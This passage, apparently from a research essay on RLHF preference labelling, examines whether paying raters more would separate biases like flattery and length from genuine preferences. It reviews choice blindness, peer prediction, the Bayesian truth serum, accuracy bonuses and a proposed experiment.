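Removing the less consistent raters therefore selects for a value, strictness about harm, but not clearly for a social group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, but raters' traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't predict inconsistency from such traits. A developer who used this filter would lose some careless raters, but also some who had read every request closely and thought most of the borderline ones were fine.

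### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from an Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, raters saw the chosen answer alone and were asked to explain their choice. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the other answer instead and still described it as the one the rater had selected. Raters objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of theirs.

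One rater had preferred an answer explaining that the name "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

The raters may still have had a preference. The swap came after they had chosen, when they could see only one answer and had little reason to suspect a trick. Some may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. In 69 of the 200 cases, or 34.5 percent, the reasons they gave fitted the answer they had chosen and not the one they were shown. In 42 cases, the reasons fitted the one they were shown, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either. So in at least a third of the cases, raters remembered something about what they had liked, even though they didn't object.

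The experiment casts doubt on explanations as evidence of a preference. If a developer asks raters to justify a label, or to confirm that they stand by it, the raters may fluently defend an answer they rejected. Defending a choice may also change what people want. Wu cites research in which falsely believing they had made a choice affected people's later choices between faces.

People seem to notice more swaps on subjects that matter to them. In the earlier research that Wu reviews, they noticed 13 percent of swapped faces at the time, but between a third and a half of the changes to their stated moral and political views. This weakly supports the idea that higher stakes make people more attentive to their own preferences. However, moral views and faces differ in many other ways, and Wu didn't vary what the raters had at stake.

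### Preferences that depend on what raters believe about the AI

A rater can have a settled preference and still change a label after learning something about the AI system. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the longer one is better if it sometimes drifts. A rater deciding which route to encourage has to guess how well the car will drive after training.

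*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect raters' choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

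People who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who saw the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If there were no ties, a random person from the first group would favour caution more than a random person from the second about 66 percent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence and covered 46 people per group, after quality checks had excluded over 40 percent of the participants.

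The experiment used driving clips, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be for written answers, but a similar effect could occur there. For example, a rater who thinks an AI system often gets medicine wrong may want it to send users to a doctor, while one who trusts it may want a direct answer, even if both care equally about the user's health.

Higher stakes would give both raters more reason to act on what they believe, but no information about how reliable the system is. They might even disagree more. A heavy penalty for mistakes could also change their beliefs, if they took it as a sign that the system was dangerous. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour as training goes on. Either would address a mistaken belief more directly than a bonus would.

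### How much particular cues affect choices

Average cue effects can hide large differences between people. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical answer without one 54 percent of the time. Yet 42 percent of users prefer the answer without the table. The order of the answers made almost no difference in these data.

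In the same analysis, 16 percent of users gave no weight to an answer's judged accuracy, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. Some of the 16 percent may not care much about accuracy, and others may care but be unable to recognise it.

Length is harder to study because longer answers often contain more of what people want. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was the better one 99.3 percent of the time, and raters chose the better one 66.9 percent of the time. The researchers then reversed which answer was longer and collected 300 new judgements from 12 of the same raters. They caution that even this doesn't separate a length bias from real quality, because cutting a good answer usually removes useful content along with padding.

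Wrong answers give a clearer measure, because anyone who accepts one has made a mistake. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) estimates that people rejected wrong AI answers 54 percent of the time when the answers were medium length, 31 percent when they were long and 25 percent when they were short. So a developer can't assume that extra length always makes an answer more persuasive.

What an AI system does before it answers can also affect whether people accept the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people accepted more of a system's answers if it had first asked them clarifying questions. Their average confidence in using an answer unchanged rose from 61 to 68. At least part of the increase was justified, since they accepted 88 percent of the paragraphs that had nothing wrong with them, compared with 81 percent without the questions.

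Personalizing an answer can make people like it less. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, some AI models were told to use what they knew about the user whenever possible. People preferred these models' answers 35 percent of the time and answers written without personal information 49 percent of the time. The preference datasets discussed earlier suggest that raters have only a modest and uneven preference for answers that agree with them.

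A reward model can also favour a cue that raters don't. Wu trained reward models on data after randomly reversing a growing share of the labels. When half are reversed, the labels contain no information about what people prefer, yet the model still tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.39). Non-attitudes may therefore do more than add harmless noise, because a model with little else to learn from can favour longer answers. Reversing 30 percent of the labels also did far more damage when Wu reversed the labels of the closest pairs rather than the clearest ones, and raters are least likely to have settled preferences about close pairs.

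### What higher stakes would do to each kind of response

None of these experiments varied what raters stood to gain or lose, so the effects in the table are predictions:

| Response | How to recognise it | Likely effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude from a rater who hasn't thought about the question | It changes when the item returns | Replaces a guess with a judgement |
| Non-attitude where there is nothing to prefer | It changes when the item returns | Produces an arbitrary rule, or another guess |
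| Constructed preference | It changes with equivalent wording | Builds a different preference from more considerations |
| Artefact of careless reading | Illogical scores on obvious cases | Makes it rarer |
| Artefact of a misread question | Interviews, or comparisons between groups of raters | Leaves the question misread |
| Genuine preference | It survives repetition and rewording | Leaves it alone, with less noise |

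Higher stakes should work best on raters who could form a view but haven't made the effort. One PRISM rater gave the same accurate answer scores of 89 and 15. The answer was about whether people can bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find. Higher stakes could give such a rater a reason to look up the rules, discover that the answer was right, and score it accordingly.

Greetings are different because raters have nothing to look up. Suppose a rater will earn $50 for picking the better of two polite greetings. The rater may guess that the checker likes short answers and choose the shorter greeting from then on. These labels would stay consistent if the comparisons were repeated, so the developer would count them as genuine preferences even though the bonus had created them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters say they are unsure, which would help here if raters didn't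 lose the bonus for it.

A misread question could mislead the developer even more. If raters think "helpful" means comforting, they may read both answers about the brain carefully at high stakes and still choose the one that praises the user. The developer might then conclude that raters value flattery above accuracy, when nobody had clearly asked them about accuracy. Asking about accuracy separately would do more to prevent this than a larger bonus.

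### Whether a considered preference is worth having anyway

Supporters of the proposal could accept that raters often have no preference beforehand. Hardly anyone prefers one of two condolence letters before reading them. If a rater reads both closely and imagines how a grieving person would feel, the resulting preference seems a better guide for an AI system than one formed in ten seconds. The definition of a real preference doesn't require raters to have reflected in advance.

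I find this reply persuasive when careful thought leads a rater to much the same conclusion each time. Whether it does depends on what they think about. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, who proposed that people have many considerations about an issue and answer from those that come to mind. Suppose 60 percent of the considerations that occur to a rater favour the warmer letter. If the rater acts on one at random, they choose the warmer letter 60 percent of the time and make the same choice on two occasions 52 percent of the time. If they think harder, weighing 25 considerations and going with the majority, their preference is more settled: they choose the warmer letter 85 percent of the time and make the same choice on two occasions 74 percent of the time.

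Now suppose the previous pair happened to include an embarrassingly sentimental letter, so that only 40 percent of the considerations that come to mind favour warmth. The hasty rater chooses the warmer letter 40 percent of the time, and the careful one only 15 percent. This irrelevant detail has shifted the hasty rater's choices by 20 points and the careful rater's by 69. More thought would reduce the detail's influence only if it also led the rater to considerations that the sentimental letter had kept from coming to mind.

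A developer can test for this by randomising an irrelevant detail, such as the previous pair or an equivalent wording of the instructions, separately from the stakes. If careful thought produces preferences worth having, the detail should matter less at high stakes. Raters should also tend to make the same choices some days later, when there is no bonus. A rater who was only guessing at the checker's taste would then have no reason to keep guessing. The developer shouldn't remind raters of their first choice, since they might repeat it just to be consistent.

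A little evidence supports the reply. People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, and they noticed more swaps when the subject was their own moral views. But in both cases they may have cared more from the start, so the results don't show that making people think harder would settle a preference they lacked. If high-stakes choices still depended on the previous pair, a developer would do better to record that the rater had no settled preference between the letters than to train an AI system on either choice.

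## How raters can be paid when no answer is correct

Even a rater with a firm preference may not report it if a different label pays better. Flat pay avoids that problem but gives raters no reason to read carefully. A developer who ties pay to performance has to define good performance, and raters with more money at stake will try harder to meet that definition, whatever it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the way developers collect feedback "determines which preferences are observed".

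When the labels have no answer key, a developer can score raters on other questions that do have answers, or compare their labels with an expert's, with other raters', or with their own earlier labels. The developer can also skip scoring and have raters use the system they helped train.

### Hiding known answers among the rest

Pairs with an agreed better answer are often called golden questions. The developer mixes them into the ordinary work and pays a bonus for getting them right, so a rater who can't tell which pairs are golden has to take care over all of them. The developer doesn't need to check much of the work. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a well-designed accuracy bonus still favours honesty when a check is unlikely, though a small chance of a bonus gives raters little reason to make an effort.

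In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for these questions. The right answer should be nearly certain, because a rater who "fails" a close pair may just have different tastes. The questions should also look like the others, or raters will try hard only on them. The researchers used a reward model to help choose golden questions from preference data and tried them on raters recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The golden questions revealed more about how people worked than traditional attention checks, which tell participants to give a particular response. The trial used bonuses with real preference labels, but its finding is about detecting careless work and doesn't show that the bonus made raters less susceptible to flattery.

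Choosing the golden questions with a reward model is also risky. If the model overvalues length, the longer answer will be "right" too often, and raters will earn more by favouring long answers. A developer can prevent this by making the longer answer wrong in half of the questions. Flattery is harder to balance, because if the flattering answer always loses, raters will learn that the developer dislikes flattery and may start marking down warm condolence letters too.

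Accuracy bonuses also become more expensive as AI systems improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI system's work carefully grows without limit as the system's errors become rare. Suppose a worker needs at least 10 cents to justify the effort of checking an answer carefully, and that careful checking catches 80 percent of errors while skipping it catches none. If the system is wrong 20 percent of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 16 points, so the bonus must be about 63 cents per correct result. If the system is wrong 1 percent of the time, checking raises that chance by only 0.8 points, so the bonus must be $12.50. The proof also covers bonuses for agreeing with other workers. A developer could plant errors in the golden questions so that careful raters always have some to find.

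### Matching an expert

Paying raters a bonus for matching an expert's ratings suits projects like InstructGPT, whose designers wanted raters to apply the designers' judgement. According to Coyne, the designers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Labels collected this way measure how well raters have learned the designers' preferences, and a larger bonus should make raters learn them faster.

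Agreement with an expert is a poor test of effort, though, when careful people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows why with its model of raters who attend to a pair with probability η and otherwise guess. Let p be the chance that an attentive rater picks A, and pₑ the chance that the expert does. The rater and the expert then agree with probability:

1/2 + 2η × (p − 1/2) × (pₑ − 1/2)

Suppose an expert and a fully attentive rater would each pick A 95 percent of the time. The attentive rater agrees with the expert on 90.5 percent of such pairs, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of them agrees on 82.4 percent. Telling these raters apart with a standard test takes about 120 checked labels. If the expert and the attentive rater would each pick A only 60 percent of the time, the agreement rates are 52.0 and 51.6 percent, and the same test takes nearly 100,000 labels.

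The paper examines how serious this is in practice on four preference datasets, using reward models to estimate how divided people would be on each pair. In three of them, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 checked labels per rater to be reasonably reliable. The fourth, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to check a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but it would still need someone to check the experts' labels.

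### Matching other raters

Paying raters to agree with one another is cheaper because it requires no expert. Lehmann's review traces the idea to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players described the same picture and scored when their descriptions matched. But Lehmann points out that players earn the most by guessing what the majority will say. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type just "lynx", because the other player probably will.

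When the question is about taste, paying raters to match each other penalises honest answers from anyone in a minority. Suppose 30 percent of raters prefer the warmer of two condolence letters and 70 percent prefer the cooler one. Each rater earns $1 if their label matches that of another rater picked at random. If everyone else is honest, a rater who prefers the warmer letter earns 30 cents on average for saying so and 70 cents for picking the cooler one.

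Suppose this rater values giving a sincere label at 10 cents. With a bonus of 10 cents, misreporting earns only 4 cents more on average, so the rater stays honest. With a bonus of $1, misreporting earns 40 cents more on average, so the rater misreports. If everyone in the minority does the same, reported support for the warm letter falls from 30 percent to zero. A developer following the proposal would conclude that the taste for warmth was a bias that disappeared when people tried harder, even though nobody's taste changed.

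Paying raters for agreeing with each other can also strengthen a bias. If flattery leads 55 percent of raters to choose the wrong answer about the brain, the other 45 percent can expect to earn more by switching to that answer, and each rater who switches reduces what the remaining honest raters can expect to earn. Raters who wrongly assume that most others share their view have no reason to misreport it, but they would probably learn what the majority thinks if they regularly saw which labels earned the bonus.

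In a more successful variant, people try to match a well-informed group. Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people made forecasts under one of three payment schemes. People whose best way to earn money was to predict what a team of proven forecasters had said were more accurate than people whose pay didn't depend on their answers. Proven forecasters are a good guide to what will happen, but no comparable group knows how warm a condolence letter should be. If a developer scored raters against a group of users, the labels would measure how well raters predict those users' tastes, which could be useful, but not what the raters themselves prefer.

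### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that also compare raters with one another but try to remove the advantage of siding with the majority. They rely on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose raters don't know exactly how many people prefer the warm letter to the cooler one. Those who prefer the warm letter guess 40 percent, while those who prefer the cooler one guess only 25 percent.

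A simple rule of this kind divides the $1 prize by how common each answer usually is. If 30 percent of raters usually pick the warm letter, two raters who match on it earn $3.33 each, and two who match on the cooler letter earn $1.43 each. A rater who prefers the warm letter now expects $1.33 for saying so (a 40 percent chance of $3.33) and 86 cents for picking the cooler letter (a 60 percent chance of $1.43).

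The developer has to know the usual shares to set these prizes. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that avoids this by asking each person for two things, their own answer and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. The score for an answer is:

log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root instead of adding them up and dividing. If 30 percent pick the warm letter and the average prediction was 25 percent, everyone who picked it scores about 0.18. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gives them. (The full version also rewards accurate predictions.)

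Before the results are in, each rater has reason to expect that their own honest answer will turn out to be surprisingly common. A rater who thinks that 40 percent of people like the warm letter also knows that people with the opposite taste will guess lower, so the average prediction should come out below 40 percent. The same reasoning works for a rater who prefers the cooler letter. The table shows what each rater would expect to earn or score:

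| Rule | Prefers warm, says so | Prefers warm, picks cooler | Prefers cooler, says so | Prefers cooler, picks warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for any match | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| $1 divided by the usual share | $1.33 | $0.86 | $1.07 | $0.83 |
| Bayesian truth serum (score) | +0.28 | −0.13 | +0.06 | −0.12 |

These advantages depend on other people being honest. Under the second rule, raters who all agreed to pick the warm letter every time would earn $3.33 per pair, far more than honest raters. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Their participants, who played a repeated game, learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information. Without peer prediction, most people were consistently truthful. Gao and colleagues suggest that these rules may do harm when an honest answer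 takes about as much effort as a strategic one. The experiment is more than a decade old and didn't involve AI answers, but raters who discuss their work online could coordinate in the same way.

The Bayesian truth serum did better in early tests. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which items they recognised on a list of names, brands and technical terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the third with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each, while in the comparison groups a random third won it. In the second, with 117 people, participants in the truth-serum groups saw after each item what their answer had earned. To tempt people to exaggerate, the researchers also paid some of them for every item they claimed to know. The table shows the share of invented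 items that people claimed to recognise:

| Experiment | Paid extra for claiming to recognise an item? | Without the truth serum | With the truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 20% | 14% |
| First | Yes, 10 cents | 42% | 14% |
| Second | No | 24% | 13% |
| Second | Yes, 25 cents | 55% | 16% |

When nobody paid them to exaggerate, people claimed to recognise nearly as many real items with the truth serum as without it, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to say yes. They may have responded to the announcement that honesty pays. In the first experiment, the researchers had also told them that a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had invented the method and published it in *Science*. A third experiment therefore gave 27 people the payments without explaining them. These people also claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, but over the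 whole survey they claimed to recognise 19 percent of them, compared with 13 percent among people who had received an explanation.

Some errors remained even with the truth serum. In the second experiment, 54 percent of people who had the truth serum and no reason to exaggerate claimed to know "interjunction", an invented term that sounds like "interjection". Weaver and Prelec think many people sincerely believed such items were real. The truth serum makes it profitable to report a sincere belief, including a mistaken one. A rater who prefers the flattering answer because they believe the brain myth would report that preference honestly and expect to be paid for it. High pay through a truth serum may therefore reduce lying and carelessness, but the labels will still contain any bias that raters don't know they have.

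After reviewing more than 25 methods of this general kind, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. The main obstacle is their complexity, because a payment can't motivate people who don't see how their answers affect it. The theory also relies on assumptions that may not hold for raters. For example, Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, lists the assumption that respondents care only about their score. But a rater who wants kinder AI systems might give up some money to push them in that direction.

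Peer prediction normally guarantees that honesty gives the highest average score, but that may not be enough when raters must reach a cut-off to win a bonus. A rater who needs 90 points cares about the chance of reaching 90, and a dishonest strategy with more variable scores might offer a better one. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, under which honesty must give the best chance of reaching the cut-off, wherever it is set. They found that no existing method naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions.

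### When people can see exactly how the payment works

A developer might also ask raters for a probability, such as the chance that most users would prefer answer A, and later pay them according to what a sample of users chose. Economists have designed payment rules that should make honest reporting a rater's best strategy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested one of the most respected of these, the binarized scoring rule, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*.

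They told students the chance that a hidden urn was red and asked them to report that chance. A student who reported a chance of q would win $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Suppose the true chance was 80 percent. A student who reported 80 would win 96 percent of the time if the urn was red and 36 percent if it was blue, or 84 percent overall. A student who reported 70 would win 91 percent of the time if it was red and 51 percent if it was blue, or 83 percent overall. Honesty was the best strategy overall, but it beat reporting 70 by only one percentage point, and reporting 70 gave the student a better chance of winning if the urn was blue.

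The researchers told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. Students who learned nothing more about the odds misreported 21.7 percent of the time. Students who could also see the exact odds for each possible report misreported 41.5 percent of the time, and their errors tended towards 50 percent. A third group learned the odds gradually from feedback after each round, and their misreporting rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. The task was easy, since the students only had to repeat a number they had just seen.

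The distortion was large enough to change a study's result. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition using the same payment rule. When participants did not see the exact odds, men rated their chance of winning a tournament about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they saw the odds, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

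A developer could make the same mistake about flattery. Suppose raters at ordinary stakes get flat pay and no explanation, while raters at high stakes get a large bonus and a table of odds. If the table moves the second group's reports towards 50 percent, flattery will seem to have less influence at high stakes. The developer should give both groups the same rule and the same explanation, and change only the size of the prize. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the evidence on other rules and concludes that the most popular ones for eliciting beliefs also discourage honest reports. Their earlier paper suggests asking a simpler question, such as which outcome is most likely, and paying people if they are right.

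### Matching one's own earlier label

*How Humans Help LLMs* recommends showing each rater some pairs twice and checking whether the two labels match. This requires no expert, and a rater with unusual tastes can pass as easily as anyone else.

The paper compares this check with the expert check by writing the chance of passing each as (1 + cη)/2, where c is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the result depends on the rater's attention. For the expert check, c is the average of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (pₑ − 1/2) over the pairs, which is 0.81 for the clear pairs above and 0.04 for the close ones. For the repeat check, c is 1 − δ, where δ describes how much an attentive rater wavers. If δ is 0.1, c is 0.9 no matter how much raters disagree with one another.

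The repeat check's advantage depends on why raters split 60 to 40 on a pair. If raters hold firm but differing views, attentive raters will repeat their labels and the check works well. But if every rater leans only slightly towards A, even attentive raters will contradict themselves almost as often as guessers, as in the earlier example of a close pair. Then c is 0.04 again, and the repeat check is no better than the expert check.

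The model also assumes that a careless rater guesses at random. A rater who wants the bonus can do better by always picking the longer answer, which takes only a glance and gives the same label every time. Suppose 50 pairs come up twice and each match earns 10 cents. The rater who picks by length earns $5, while a careful rater who matches on 68 percent of the pairs, the rate in the small study of repeated comparisons described earlier, earns $3.40. At $1 per match, the gap grows from $1.60 to $16, so more raters will be tempted to pick by length. Length will then influence labels more at high stakes than at low stakes, and the developer may conclude that people really want longer answers.

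Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency, choosing the same answer when a pair is shown again, as one test of a genuine preference, but a developer who pays for consistency gives raters a reason to fake it. Even if nobody fakes it, a rater who always falls for flattery earns as much as one who really does value warmth. Swapping the order of the answers the second time would expose a rater who always picks the first one. To expose a rater who always picks the longer one, the developer would need golden questions in which the longer answer is wrong.

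### How many checks a bonus needs

The result of any check depends partly on luck, because an attentive rater can fail and a careless one can pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how much this costs the company paying the raters. In its model, the company announces how pay will depend on the checks, and the rater then decides how attentive to be, weighing money against effort. Ideally, the company could observe attention directly and pay for exactly the amount it wants, but a real company sees only the results of n checks. Because raters dislike risk, it has to compensate them for the chance that bad luck will lower their pay.

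The paper compares two simple contracts. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus if the rater passes enough checks, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the share passed. As the number of checks, n, grows, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the binary contract and 1/n for the linear one. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts it to about a fourteenth with a binary contract and to a hundredth with a linear one. The paper also proves that no contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n. These are long-run rates, so they don't show which contract costs less when a developer can afford only 20 checks.

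The binary contract is slower to approach the ideal because all the money depends on one cut-off. Raters aim somewhat above it to be safe, but an unlucky run of checks can still cost them the entire bonus. Under a linear contract, one unlucky check costs very little. If raters didn't mind risk, a linear contract could reach the ideal with any number of checks.

Earlier work by Frick and colleagues (2023) favoured binary contracts, finding that their shortfall shrinks exponentially fast. That result assumes people choose from a fixed list of effort levels, such as "careful" and "careless", which a company can soon tell apart. But raters can also be slightly less careful than the company wants, which is much harder to detect.

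Better checks also reduce the number that a company needs. The paper measures how informative one check is with a quantity called Fisher information, which here equals:

c² / (1 − c²η²)

If raters pay attention 90 percent of the time, this value is about 2.4 for a check with c = 0.9 and about 0.1 for one with c = 0.3. Under a linear contract, the company would need roughly 24 times as many of the weaker checks to get equally close to the ideal. In the paper's simulations, repeated pairs generally worked better than expert checks, especially on PKU, the dataset with the most close pairs. The simulations assume particular formulas for how much raters value money and dislike effort, so the exact figures may not apply to real raters.

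The model's ideal rater is attentive but not necessarily unbiased, so even a perfect contract would not remove biases that attentive raters share.

### Living with the result

Researchers who study gambles can avoid scoring rules by playing out a randomly chosen decision for real money, as Holt and Laury did. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), each participant had a 10 percent chance of being paid this way. In one experiment, 254 participants also rated responses, but those ratings had no effect on the bonus. Researchers can settle a gamble within minutes, but someone may have to follow an AI system's advice for weeks to learn its value.

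People who ask an AI system about their own problems already have something at stake. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting labels from them instead of from hired raters. To find out whose labels to trust, the developer shows users answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. These users receive no bonus, so they have no financial reason to misreport. But the developer will also give less weight to someone who really likes the weaker model's plainer style, and may lose a real preference as a result.

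A developer could also arrange for hired raters to use the system they helped to train. If the system learns from 1,000 raters, each has almost no influence on it and therefore little reason to read more carefully. Raters in a small group have more influence, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose ten raters each say how warm the system should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. If nine of the requests average 4 and the tenth rater wants 6, asking for 6 brings the average to 4.2, while asking for 10 brings it to 4.6, which is closer to what this rater wants.

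If the developer used the median (the middle request), this rater would gain nothing by exaggerating. But the median doesn't reflect how far requests are from the middle, so a few people who want a much warmer system would have no more effect than a few who want it slightly warmer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites research that found a similar conflict in RLHF between giving raters a reason to be honest and training the best system.

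The developer could avoid this conflict by training a separate version for each rater on only that rater's labels. Raters would then have no reason to exaggerate or to guess what others think, although a single rater may not produce enough labels to train a good version. The labels would measure what raters expect to enjoy using, and those expectations can be wrong. For example, a rater who kept choosing flattering answers might tire of the flattery after a week. Asking about regret, as suggested earlier, could help show whether the original choices were biased or the rater had just heard enough praise.

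## An experiment to test the idea, and the alternatives to it

No published experiment seems to have varied raters' stakes to find out which influences on their preference labels are biases. Researchers have offered bonuses to annotators whose answers they could score as right or wrong, and have modelled how pay affects effort in preference labelling. But nobody appears to have checked whether the influences that shrink at higher stakes are the ones raters would disown. An experiment could check this with existing tools, though it would need many raters.

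### What researchers have tried so far

The closest trial tested judgments of greenhouse gas figures rather than preferences. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people recruited online ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly read from it, and asked whether the figure was right. Everyone earned £1.95 for the task, and a random half were also told that the most accurate tenth would get another £0.75.

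The offer of a bonus did not improve accuracy. It was worth only 7.5 pence to the average annotator, so the result is weak evidence about high stakes. Annotators may also have made few mistakes that more effort could fix. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the reporting rules. And since every table had a right answer, the trial couldn't test how a bonus affects preferences.

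*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) also studied incentives for people who make decisions with AI advice. It found that incentives can improve those decisions or make them worse, depending on how the incentives are designed.

Work on preference labels has mostly treated effort as a way to reduce noise. In the model that Liu and colleagues use for their golden questions, a rater's commitment serves as β. At 0 the rater labels at random, and at 1 the rater follows the Bradley–Terry rule. More effort can't shrink a bias in this model, and neither can more attention in the model from *How Humans Help LLMs*.

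In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five labellers stated how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. They didn't actually pay, because charging people for AI answers is difficult to arrange. The paper relies on earlier findings that real and hypothetical payments usually give fairly similar results.

*Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute's agenda for research on systematic errors by raters, lists eight example problems, including whether raters should discuss their preferences first and whether more time to reflect helps. Varying the stakes is not among them.

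### Three levels of stakes and edited answers

To test the proposal, researchers could first have every rater judge 50 pairs at flat pay. They would then randomly assign raters to flat pay, a possible $10 bonus or a possible $150 bonus for another 50 pairs. The first block would measure each rater's cue effects under the same conditions. The group that stays on flat pay would show the effects of practice and tiredness alone.

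The bonus has to depend on something other than matching another person's taste. The researchers could hide 20 pairs with a known better answer in the second block and pay the bonus if the rater chose the better answer in one of those pairs, drawn at random. If all 20 pairs were about facts, raters could relax whenever they saw two condolence letters, so some pairs should be condolence letters, with one letter in each pair getting the dead person's name wrong in the last paragraph.

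These pairs also show whether effort rose, if a careful reader can catch the errors. Time alone is weaker evidence of effort. In the emissions trial, the time annotators spent barely correlated with their accuracy, and Enke and colleagues found that a large bonus increased time spent much more than accuracy.

The researchers would edit the answers to vary the cues. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to add a cue, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any general effect of rewriting appeared in both. The edits still need checking, because they can change an answer's content along with the cue. In one of their examples, the plain answer gives three benefits of exercise, and the padded version adds a recommended duration and the name of a stress hormone. A rater who prefers the padded version may want the extra information.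 A separate team could list the claims in each version and discard pairs whose lists differ.

In each pair, one random draw would decide which answer gets the praise and another would decide which gets the padding, so each label would provide evidence about both cues. A third draw would decide which answer follows a simple user request, such as one for a list. Following the request is the reference feature for the ratio test. A second reference feature, such as a pleasant layout, would help to show whether the first had itself changed.

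Two more features would serve as controls. The first could be a star that a computer assigns to one answer at random. The instructions would explain this, so any influence the star has is an error. The second would be emojis. Raters would say at the start whether they like them, and one answer in some pairs would contain a few. If higher stakes can separate biases from tastes, raising them should reduce the influence of the star but not that of the emojis. If the method fails this easy test, researchers shouldn't use it to decide what to do about flattery.

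Both choices must also involve the same amount of work. In the emissions trial, annotators who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the one on the screen rejected fewer figures. Raters who had to explain only surprising choices would probably make fewer of them.

To measure noise, raters would judge ten pairs from the second block again at the end of that block, and other pairs again in a later session. Some of the repeated pairs should have reworded instructions, because Ghafouri and colleagues point out that detecting non-attitudes takes repeated items across sessions, while detecting constructed preferences takes equivalent items in different words. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested AI models only on pairs where people had strong preferences, because slight ones were so inconsistent. That makes sense for testing a model, but this study should keep close pairs because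 cues probably have the most influence when two answers are otherwise about equally good.

Finally, after every 25 pairs, raters would report how tense they felt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available datasets usually lack direct records of raters' time on task, breaks and earlier exposure to distressing content, so the study should record these too. The researchers shouldn't adjust the main result for tension, because if the bonus makes raters tense and tension changes their labels, the adjustment would hide part of the bonus's effect.

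### Showing raters their own cue effect

About a week later, raters would return for a session at flat pay. Each would see a summary of their choices in the first block, for example that they picked the answer with praise 34 times out of 50. They would then say whether praise should count in an answer's favour, count against it or make no difference. The summary would cover only the first block, because a summary of the second would look different for raters whose bias the bonus had reduced.

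Economists have tried something similar with gambles. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first offered people simple rules that would make some choices for them. One rule was that someone who picks gamble A from A, B and C should also pick A from just A and B. People adopted six standard rules of this kind about 85 percent of the time, but adopted deliberately unattractive reversals of them only about 10 percent of the time.

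When the same people chose between gambles themselves, they often broke the rules they had adopted. The researchers then showed them each conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule or do nothing. People changed their choice to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, which suggests that the choice had been a mistake. They dropped the rule in 13 percent. In more than a third of cases they left the conflict as it was, so what they really wanted is unclear.

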